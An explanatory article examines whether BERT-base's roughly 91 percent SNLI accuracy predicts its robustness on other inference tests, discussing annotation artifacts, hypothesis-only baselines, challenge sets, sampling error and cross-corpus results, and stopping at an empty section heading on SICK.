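# Does SNLI accuracy near 91 percent predict how robust a fine-tuned BERT model is on other inference tests?

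## What SNLI measures and what a score near 91 percent means

Natural language inference (NLI), earlier called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of judging how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.

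These examples come from the instructions for the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 such pairs presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). BERT-base, the smaller of two language models introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), labels about 91 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly after training on its training pairs. How well this score predicts the model's accuracy on other sentences depends partly on what the test pairs contain.

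### How workers wrote and labelled the pairs

The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 descriptions of about 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. For each caption, a worker who could not see the photo wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Since every premise yields one hypothesis per label, the three labels are almost equally common.

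Bowman and colleagues then checked about a tenth of the corpus, including every development and test pair, by having four more workers label each pair. With the author's own label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, which counts as correct. For the premise "An older and younger man smiling" and the hypothesis "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", four votes went to neutral and one to entailment. About 2 percent of the checked pairs had no label with three votes. Researchers normally leave these out, which reduces the test set from 10,000 pairs to 9,824. Most of the 550,152 training pairs carry only their author's label. Among the checked pairs, that label differed from the gold label 6.8 percent of the time, so a majority would presumably reject a similar share of the training labels.

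Labeling contradictions also requires a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which a boat sinks in the Pacific in the premise and in the Atlantic in the hypothesis. Readers will call this a contradiction if they assume a single sinking, but neutral if they allow for two boats. SNLI mostly avoids the problem because both sentences describe one photo, so a worker can assume that the dog in the hypothesis is the dog in the caption. A high SNLI score therefore measures how well a model's labels match those given under this convention, for scenes that someone could photograph.

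In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) considered SNLI too narrow. They pointed out that reasoning about time, belief and possibility is so rare in SNLI that it hardly affects a model's score. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Workers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions as for SNLI. The training set and the "matched" development and test sets come from five of the genres, and the "mismatched" development and test sets come from the other five.

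### Fine-tuning BERT-base

BERT-base starts out with no knowledge of the three labels. In a first stage, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They hid some of the words for the model to predict, and they also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Fine-tuning is the second stage, and for SNLI it works like this:

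1. A tokenizer cuts both sentences into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and joins them into one sequence: a classification marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis, another separator. The usual version, bert-base-uncased, ignores capital letters.
2. Each piece gets a vector of 768 numbers. It is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the piece itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to.
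3. Twelve transformer layers recompute each vector as a function of all the others, so the words of the hypothesis affect the vectors of the premise and the other way round. The final vector at the classification marker, *C*, stands for the pair as a whole.
4. The output layer holds one row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying *C* by row *w_k* gives a score for label *k*, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities: *p_k* = exp(*w_k* · *C*) / Σ_j exp(*w_j* · *C*).
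5. The loss for the pair is −log *p* of the correct label. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower it.

Suppose the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 0.17. If it is neutral, the loss is 2.17, which changes the weights much more. Only the output layer's 2,304 weights are new, but the optimizer changes all 110 million.

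Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 16 or 32 pairs. With about 549,000 labelled training pairs and batches of 32, two epochs come to about 34,000 updates. These updates don't involve a definition of inference, so any regularity that lowers the loss can end up in the weights. That includes annotation artifacts, which are the workers' habits of wording hypotheses in ways that give away the label.

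### The published scores and their sampling error

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) fine-tuned the uncased BERT-base on SNLI with three labels and default settings, and got 90.4 percent on the test set. In *SMART*, a paper about a modified form of fine-tuning, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary BERT-base as a baseline and got 90.8 percent on the test set and 91.0 percent on the development set. Lidor-Mashiach's 2026 model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *BERT Base fine tuned on SNLI*, gives self-reported scores of 90.88 percent on the 9,824 test pairs and 91.05 percent on the 9,842 development pairs.

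Always guessing the most common label scores 34.3 percent on SNLI. The best classifier in the 2015 SNLI paper, which used counts of words and word pairs, reached 78.2 percent. The highest score in the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, an informal list of published results, is 93.1 percent, from a 2021 system built on the larger model RoBERTa-large. Jiang and colleagues report that BERT-base scored 78.1 percent on the development set after training on 5,493 pairs and 86.7 percent after training on 54,936. Gaining about four more points, to reach nearly 91 percent, took ten times as many pairs.

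BERT-base scores about seven points lower when fine-tuned and tested on MultiNLI than on SNLI, so accuracies on the two are not directly comparable. In 2018 it scored 84.6 percent on MultiNLI's matched test set and 83.4 on the mismatched one, again with three labels. *BERT Base fine tuned on MNLI* (Lidor-Mashiach, 2026), a companion card that is also self-reported, gives 83.94 and 84.45 percent on the corresponding development sets. The MultiNLI sentences are harder for the model. Noisier labels are unlikely to explain the gap, since individual workers agreed with the gold label almost equally often in the two corpora (89.0 percent in SNLI, 88.7 in MultiNLI).

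The published scores of 90.4, 90.8 and 90.88 percent may differ only by chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An accuracy of 90.88 percent on 9,824 pairs means 8,928 correct and 896 wrong, which gives a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 90.31 to 91.45 percent and includes all three scores.

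That is precise by the standards of the field. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard language-processing test sets are too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers claim on them, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for evaluation statistics. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a score of 50 percent on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems.

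The largest gap among the three scores is 0.48 points. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.42 points, so the gap is well within chance. They are not quite independent, because both models labelled the same test set and probably stumbled over many of the same pairs. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, which usually shrinks the error of the difference. By his formula the gap would pass the conventional 5 percent threshold if the two models' hits and misses had a correlation of about 0.65 or higher. The headline accuracies alone do not reveal that correlation. (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list 10,000 test pairs, not 9,824. Had they counted the pairs without a gold label as errors, their 90.4 would mean 92.0 percent on the rest, a full point above the other two results, so they very likely left those pairs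 out too.)

Another correction widens the interval because the test pairs come in threes that share a caption, and a model that misreads the caption may get all three wrong. For groups of three, Miller's adjustment for grouped questions multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 2*r*), where *r* is the correlation between answers within a group. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 0.29 to 0.32, and even perfect correlation would raise it only to 0.50.

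The interval covers how much one trained model's score would vary if similar workers had written another 9,824 hypotheses for similar captions. It doesn't include the variation from retraining, since each run starts with a different random output layer and sees the pairs in a different order. It also doesn't indicate how the model would score on other kinds of sentences.

### Testing the model on other sentences

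Researchers have gone beyond the SNLI test set in three main ways. The most direct is to test the trained model on another corpus. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used MultiNLI and SICK, a set of just under 10,000 pairs built automatically from descriptions of images and videos. A fall in accuracy on another corpus is realistic but hard to explain, because the two corpora can differ at once in topic, sentence length, how the hypotheses were written and the working definition of contradiction.

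A challenge set is narrower, with examples written to expose one suspected weakness. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They used templates to generate a set of 30,000 pairs called HANS. In half of the pairs, that rule and two more specific versions of it give the wrong answer. One such pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Failure on pairs like this points to a cause, but other data are needed to learn how often such sentences occur in ordinary text.

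The remaining approach is to edit SNLI's own sentences and compare the model's answers before and after. Some edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should leave the correct label unchanged. Others should change it. For example, replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" in "There are animals outdoors" changes the label for the running dogs example from entailment to contradiction. Almost everything else stays constant, so a new error is easy to attribute to the edit. The weakness is that the edit may not have affected the label as the experimenter intended.

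Some of these tests have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues chose two for HANS because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader could also infer from the wording that he did not, which suggests contradiction. The models they tested still had three output labels, so they took the most probable one and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

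One could instead add the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compare the sum with the entailment probability. The two methods can disagree. If a model gives 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, picking the most probable label gives entailment, but adding gives non-entailment by 0.60 to 0.40. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the methods, because their models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results.

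Merging neutral and contradiction into one non-entailment label changes how to read a score. Random guessing gets 50 percent on HANS and about 33 percent on a balanced three-label test. With two labels, always answering non-entailment would score 66 percent on SNLI. Confusing neutral with contradiction also stops counting as an error, so the same predictions never score lower with two labels than with three.

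### Four meanings of "predict"

SNLI accuracy might predict how accurate a model will be on other tests, or only whether a model with a higher SNLI score also tends to do better on them. It can predict one without the other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI and tested them on the matched development set of MultiNLI, with three labels throughout. Every model lost between about 15 and 30 points, so the SNLI scores were a poor guide to accuracy on MultiNLI. Yet no model scored higher on MultiNLI than one that had beaten it on SNLI.

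A third reading is that a benchmark can rank models well overall and still not help in choosing between two that tie on it. Two of the six models, KIM and ESIM + ELMo, both scored 88.6 percent on SNLI, but on MultiNLI they scored 61.7 and 64.2. With nearly 10,000 pairs in that set, the 2.5-point gap is about three and a half standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs. This is the relevant reading for someone comparing several BERT-base models that all score near 91 percent.

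An SNLI score near 91 percent doesn't rule out complete failure on a particular type of sentence pair. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned bert-base-uncased on MultiNLI, where it reached the usual high accuracy, then tested it on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 0 percent of them right. A model can fail this way and still score well because overall accuracy is an average over sentence types, weighted by how common each type is in the test set. If SNLI's test set had no swapped pairs, failing on them wouldn't affect the score. If they made up half a percent of the test set, or 49 pairs, a model that got them all wrong would lose half a point, which is less than the margin of error on its score.

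## Evidence from the corpus: how much of the score shortcuts could earn

A model can label an SNLI pair correctly without using the premise. In 2018 two research groups trained classifiers that used only the hypotheses, and these still got more than two thirds of the SNLI test pairs right. The way the crowd workers wrote the hypotheses made this possible.

### How the workers gave the labels away

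A worker paid small sums to write true, possible and false captions over and over will soon settle on a few quick recipes. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) illustrates them with the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For entailment, the worker removed detail: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For neutral, the worker made up a motive: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For contradiction, the worker used "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

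These three sentences and their labels are fine individually, but so many workers used the same recipes that vague counts became associated with entailment, motives with neutral and negation with contradiction. The instructions probably encouraged this. Their entailment example mentioned animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in SNLI. Their neutral example included "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this are typical of neutral hypotheses. "Cat" indicates contradiction, presumably because so many of the photos show dogs.

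To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word *w* and each label *l* in the training set:

PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) · *p*(*l*)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. Unrelated words and labels have a PMI of 0. PMI also equals log [ *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ], which compares the label's frequency among hypotheses containing the word with its overall frequency. Each SNLI label has a frequency of about 1/3, so the maximum PMI is log 3, or about 1.10.

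Suppose a word occurs in 5,000 hypotheses and 4,400 of them are contradictions. Then *p*(*l* | *w*) is 0.88 and the PMI is 0.97. A word that occurs only five times, always in contradictions, would get the maximum PMI of 1.10, although five occurrences could be a coincidence and would hardly affect accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count for every label. The rare word then has 105 contradictions out of 305 and a PMI of 0.03, while the common word has 4,500 out of 5,300 and a PMI of 0.93.

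No single word is enough to predict many labels. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction, the most frequent appears in 3.2 percent of SNLI's contradictions. A classifier has to combine many clues, including the length of the hypothesis. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

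*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler measure, *p*(*l* | *w*) itself, and found similar words. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" the paper counts in SNLI were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Three of its top ten words for contradiction refer to sleep. Most captions describe people doing something, and a worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is asleep.

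### Hypothesis-only scores

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, on the SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0 percent on the three-label test set, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues removed the part of InferSent, a neural model that was competitive on SNLI at the time, that processes the premise. It scored 69.0 percent. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, got 70 percent from RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT-base with more pre-training. These stronger models improved on fastText by only about 3 points at most, so about 70 percent may be close to the highest score a model can get from hypotheses alone.

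Hypotheses alone predict the label less well in MultiNLI than in SNLI. A fastText classifier trained on MultiNLI hypotheses scored 53.9 percent on the matched test set and 52.3 percent on the mismatched one. Poliak and colleagues trained a separate hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets, and on six of them the model did better than always guessing the most common label. It did no better than that on SICK, where automatic rules generated the sentences and workers only judged the pairs. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two corpora whose workers wrote the hypotheses, but the other datasets, including SICK, showed no consistent pattern based on how they were built.

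Mathew (2026) reports a lower figure for SNLI, 57.7 percent, for a hypothesis-only ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters. The paper, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, is about giving less weight to training examples with guessable labels. The 57.7 figure is unreliable because the paper's results table gives 45.80 percent for the same model, and elsewhere Mathew attributes the 57.7 to Poliak and colleagues, who reported 69.0.

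Another of Mathew's results fits the lower number better. The full model scored 89.3 percent, and the hypothesis-only model agreed with it on 49.85 percent of pairs. If the hypothesis-only model had scored 57.7 percent, and its correct answers had been independent of the full model's, both would have been right on about 51.5 percent of pairs, which is already more than 49.85. In any case, a low score from this classifier means that it found fewer artifacts than fastText did, not that SNLI has fewer of them.

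Artifacts in the hypotheses could account for up to about 70 of the 91 points. The other 21 or so have to come from using the premise, unless someone builds a much better hypothesis-only model. BERT may still have labelled many of the 70 percent by comparing the two sentences, even though those labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

### Easy and hard test pairs

To see how models do when guessing from the hypothesis fails, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set in two. Pairs that their fastText classifier labelled correctly without the premise are "easy", and the rest are "hard". The classifier scored 67.0 percent, so about 33 percent of the test pairs are hard, or roughly 3,240 of 9,824.

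They then trained three pre-BERT models on all of SNLI and scored them on each part. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports a similar test of BERT, without stating the model's size. BERT scored 90.53 percent on the full test set and 80.53 percent on the hard pairs. The paper doesn't give a score for the easy pairs, but we can calculate it from the other two. Hard pairs make up about 33 percent of the test set, so if *x* is the easy score, 0.33 × 80.53 + 0.67 × *x* = 90.53, and *x* is about 95.5 percent.

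| Model, trained on SNLI with three labels | All test pairs | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM (2018 run) | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 |
| ESIM (2018 run) | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 |
| DIIN (2018 run) | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 |
| BERT (2019 run) | 90.53 | 80.53 | about 95.5 (calculated) |

BERT got about 930 test pairs wrong, and about 630 of those, or two thirds, were hard pairs, which make up only a third of the test set. But BERT's advantage over the older models is also mostly on hard pairs. It scored four points higher than DIIN overall, and about 2.6 of those points came from hard pairs. If BERT had only been better at picking up the clues that fastText uses, its gains would have been on the easy pairs.

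Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the gap between easy and hard pairs that the three older models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Some hard pairs are probably ambiguous or have a questionable gold label, and even a model that used both sentences properly would get many of those wrong. A human score on the hard pairs alone would help separate the two explanations.

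The hard pairs also still contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" creates a new artifact, because the word is then left mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. More generally, the hard pairs are the ones fastText got wrong, so the clues as fastText weighs them point to the wrong label in every pair. A model that copied fastText would score 0 percent on them, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. BERT's 80.5 percent is therefore a score on a test with misleading clues. BERT would presumably do somewhat better on a test with no clues, though worse than its 95.5 percent on pairs where the clues are all helpful.

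The share of hard pairs also explains some of the difference between SNLI and MultiNLI scores. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI with three labels, scored 84.6 percent on the matched test set and 76.8 percent on its hard part. About 46 percent of those test pairs are hard, so BERT's accuracy on the easy ones works out to about 91.3 percent. The gap of 14.5 points is close to the 15 points on SNLI. If 46 percent of SNLI's test pairs were also hard, and BERT kept its scores on both parts, its total would be 88.6 percent instead of 90.5. On this estimate, about two of the six points between the two corpora arise because a model can guess the labels of more pairs in SNLI.

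### Training and testing on nonsense

Researchers can also corrupt the sentences, rather than remove the premise, and measure how much accuracy remains. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that they fine-tuned BERT on corrupted pairs whose sentences no longer made sense and tested it on normal pairs, then did the reverse. Lappin calls the scores in both cases unreasonably high and takes them as a sign that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues.

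The two directions support different conclusions. If a model trained on sentences damaged into nonsense does well on normal pairs, the damaged sentences must still contain enough clues to learn the labels from. A model trained on intact sentences may not use the same clues, since it has more to learn from.

Testing a normally trained model on corrupted sentences reveals more about the model itself, but the result depends on how much meaning the corruption leaves intact. A person who saw only "dogs running field" instead of "Two dogs are running through a field" would still guess that "animals outdoors" follows from it. A model with three output labels also cannot reject a pair as meaningless, so it has to pick one of them, and the original label may well be the most sensible choice.

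Some of the SNLI score requires very little grammar, since the word-counting classifier of 2015 reached 78.2 percent with hardly any information about word order. BERT scores about 12 points higher, and any correct answers it couldn't get from word counts may depend on sentence structure. But as with the hypothesis-only scores, we can't tell from the 78.2 percent how BERT arrives at its labels for the pairs that the simpler classifier also gets right.

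### Does a model that could ignore the premise do so?

A model may use the premise even when the label can be guessed without it. Srikanth and Rudinger argue this with a thought experiment. Suppose a person learns a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. They have to rely on the clues if half of each example is hidden, but they may still learn to do the task properly if they see everything. A hypothesis-only model is like the person who sees only half of each example, so its score is not evidence of what another model learned from complete pairs.

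To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full SNLI pairs with three labels, and it scored 91 percent on the test set. They then picked test pairs that probably contained artifacts, because either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly. One author rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which the girl walks the ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment.

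They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label, 300 in total. A model that ignores the premise has to give the same answer before and after the edit, so it can't be right both times. The RoBERTa model labelled about 73 percent of the edited pairs correctly:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on the edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
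| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

By comparison, a bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16 percent, about half what random guessing would score. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise, and often does so even when that means overriding a strong clue in the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model was consistently above 70 percent, but it got only 21 of the 50 pairs (42 percent) right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. With 50 pairs, the 95 percent margin is about 14 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and those for the other five label changes. The model possibly did worse here because neutral hypotheses contain invented details, such as a motive, that rarely occur in entailed ones. The wording still looks neutral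 even when the new premise confirms the detail.

The 73 percent is also well below the model's usual 91 percent, though debatable labels may account for some of the gap. The second author labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended labels. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which corresponds to agreement on roughly 85 percent of pairs.

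*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea. It took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random. The new premise normally has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the answer should change to neutral. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI with three labels, changed its answer 74.6 percent of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, it still predicted entailment or contradiction.

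The same kind of model did much better after training on other data. BERT-base changed its answer 99.8 percent of the time on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with two labels, and 98.0 percent of the time on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Yet models can score very well on SQuAD 2.0 with part of the input missing, so a high partial-input score doesn't imply that a model trained on the full input ignores the rest. The model trained on MultiNLI does ignore the rest to some extent, but only testing the full model could show this.

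Elazar and colleagues had planned to include SNLI but dropped it after checking 50 swapped pairs by hand, because neutral was the correct label for only 70 percent of them. The captions often mention the same few kinds of people. In one swapped pair, the premise has a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis has a person with a big bag walking over rough ground. SNLI's convention treats them as the same person, so the correct label is contradiction. A model that kept its old answer after a swap could be right, so counting changed answers would not measure whether a model uses the premise.

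The MultiNLI result of 74.6 percent is the closest available for BERT-base, but it may not hold for a model trained on SNLI. Labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone more often in SNLI than in MultiNLI, so an SNLI model could rely less on the premise. However, RoBERTa-base did fairly well on the edited SNLI premises. Even a model that scored perfectly on swapped premises could be using other shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues note that a model that compares how many words the two sentences share would pass easily, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

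They also showed that a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it uses the premise. T5-large, a larger language model, scored 89.3 percent on MultiNLI's development set after ordinary fine-tuning and changed its answer for 71.5 percent of the swapped premises. They fine-tuned it again with extra training pairs that had random premises and the label neutral. Its accuracy was still 89.3 percent, but it now changed its answer for 99.7 percent of the swapped premises. A hypothesis-only baseline could not have distinguished the two versions either, because it is a separate model and its score would be the same for both.

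## Evidence from testing on other inference corpora

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested BERT-base and five older models on corpora that the models had not trained on. After training on SNLI, BERT-base scored 90.4 percent on SNLI's test set, 75.5 percent on MultiNLI (14.9 points lower) and 56.9 percent on SICK (33.5 points lower). The two drops have mostly different causes.

### Six models, three corpora

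The six models cover the main designs of the time. BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a vector separately and compare the two vectors. ESIM also compares individual words in the premise with those in the hypothesis. KIM works similarly but adds facts from WordNet, a database of relations between words. ESIM + ELMo is ESIM with word vectors from a pre-trained language model. The sixth model is BERT-base.

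Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained each model on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined. They considered SICK too small to train on and used all 9,840 of its pairs for testing. All three corpora have the same three labels. These are the results after training on SNLI:

| Model, trained on SNLI with three labels | SNLI test | MultiNLI matched development | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
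| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |
| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

On MultiNLI, BERT-base beat the next best model by 11.3 points. On SICK it led by 0.2 points, which is well within sampling error.

When BERT-base was trained on MultiNLI instead, it scored 84.0 percent on MultiNLI, 80.4 on SNLI and 55.0 on SICK. Training on both corpora gave 90.6 percent on SNLI and 59.1 on SICK. Adding nearly 400,000 MultiNLI pairs to the SNLI training data improved the SICK score by only 2.2 points.

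### Two ways to count the loss on MultiNLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that BERT-base trained on SNLI scored 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI. When trained on MultiNLI, it scored only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI. They concluded that training on several genres helps a model generalize.

But this measure mixes two things, because MultiNLI is also harder for a model that trained on it. We can separate them by keeping the test fixed and changing only the training corpus:

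| BERT-base tested on | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on the other corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |
| SNLI | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |

So 6.4 of the 14.9 points reflect the harder test, and 8.5 reflect the mismatched training data. The apparent advantage of training on MultiNLI also disappears, since the mismatch lowered accuracy slightly more on SNLI. It disappears for the other five models too, which lost 15.6 to 17.6 points to the mismatch on MultiNLI and 19.5 to 22.3 on SNLI.

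One likely reason is that SNLI's labels are easier to guess from the hypothesis alone than MultiNLI's. A model trained on SNLI can learn the clues in its hypotheses, while one trained on MultiNLI learns a somewhat different set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wonder whether the two corpora have different annotation artifacts. MultiNLI's smaller training set probably also contributes a little.

The 14.9-point loss is still the relevant figure for predicting how an SNLI-trained BERT-base will do on MultiNLI, but the 8.5 points better indicate how much of what the model learned was specific to SNLI.

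### Does a change of genre explain it?

SNLI and MultiNLI were collected in the same way and define their labels mostly the same way, but their text clearly differs. In one SNLI pair, a young family feels the ocean waves at their feet, and the entailed hypothesis is "A family is at the beach", so the model has to recognize a scene. In a MultiNLI pair from a story, the premise is "Kal tangled both of Adrin's arms, keeping the blades far away", which entails that Adrin's arms were tangled and his blades were away from Kal. The model has to keep track of who did what to whom, without being told whose blades they are.

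But a change of genre alone can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained BERT-base on only the telephone conversations in MultiNLI. It scored 81.4 percent on other telephone pairs, 82.3 on letters and 80.8 on face-to-face conversations. If each genre had about 2,000 test pairs (a fifth of a MultiNLI development set), each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

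Lappin describes a similar result for scientific text. Sadat and Caragea (2024) built a corpus from five subfields of computer science and fine-tuned RoBERTa on it. When they tested the model on a different subfield, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only about 2 percent. Lappin nevertheless cites the losses in the 2019 version of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's paper as evidence that BERT has trouble generalizing inference to substantially different cases. The two findings are compatible if the loss depends on how the corpora differ. A new topic alone may matter little when the same people collected all the pairs in the same way.

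Genre may still explain some of the 8.5 points, because SNLI's photo captions differ more from a novel or a government report than a telephone call differs from a letter. Telephone calls and letters are both ordinary prose about all sorts of subjects, whereas SNLI's premises describe photos, so a model trained on them has seen few examples of reasoning about beliefs or past events.

### Do pre-trained models lose less?

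Hendrycks and colleagues also compared BERT-base with older models, and concluded that pre-trained transformers are considerably more robust to new kinds of text. They reported inference results only for pre-trained models, so the comparison with older models is based on other tasks. The appendix to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* gives the full results, some of which are below. The LSTM and ConvNet are older kinds of neural network that here start from ready-made word vectors. For sentence similarity, the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. For sentiment, it is the percentage of reviews that the model correctly classifies as positive or negative.

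| Task and change of text | LSTM (word2vec) | ConvNet (GloVe) | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 |
| Similarity: headlines to other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 |
| Sentiment: short expert reviews to long lay reviews | 87.5 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 |
| Sentiment: long lay reviews to short expert reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 |

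BERT-base has the highest score in every case, and usually the smallest drop. The exception is the move from expert to lay reviews, where the ConvNet lost 3.8 points and BERT-base lost 4.4.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that BERT-base's higher starting accuracy alone doesn't explain why it loses less. The last row supports them, since the ConvNet and BERT-base were less than a point apart on lay reviews but 7.6 points apart on expert ones. The researchers suggest that the variety of the pre-training text and the way the models learn from it may help. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe vectors came from about 840 billion words and word-like units, while BERT's pre-training used only about 3 billion.

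Model size doesn't seem to be the reason either. In their sentiment tests, larger versions of BERT did not have smaller losses than BERT-base. The advantage of pre-training may also not extend to every kind of change. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that pre-trained transformers were less robust than traditional models on noisy data.

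Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models trained on SNLI on other inference corpora. On MultiNLI, BERT-base scored 14.9 points lower than on SNLI, while the five older models lost between 24.4 and 30.4. This fits the general pattern that pre-trained models are more robust, although ESIM + ELMo also used a pre-trained language model and still lost 24.4. On SICK, however, BERT-base had no such advantage. It lost 33.5 points, and the others lost between 31.6 and 33.7.

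Unfamiliar subject matter probably doesn't explain this. SICK's sentences come from descriptions of photos and videos, so they are closer to SNLI's captions than most of MultiNLI is. In the similarity task above, BERT-base lost only 2.3 points going from image captions to video captions.

### How SICK differs from SNLI

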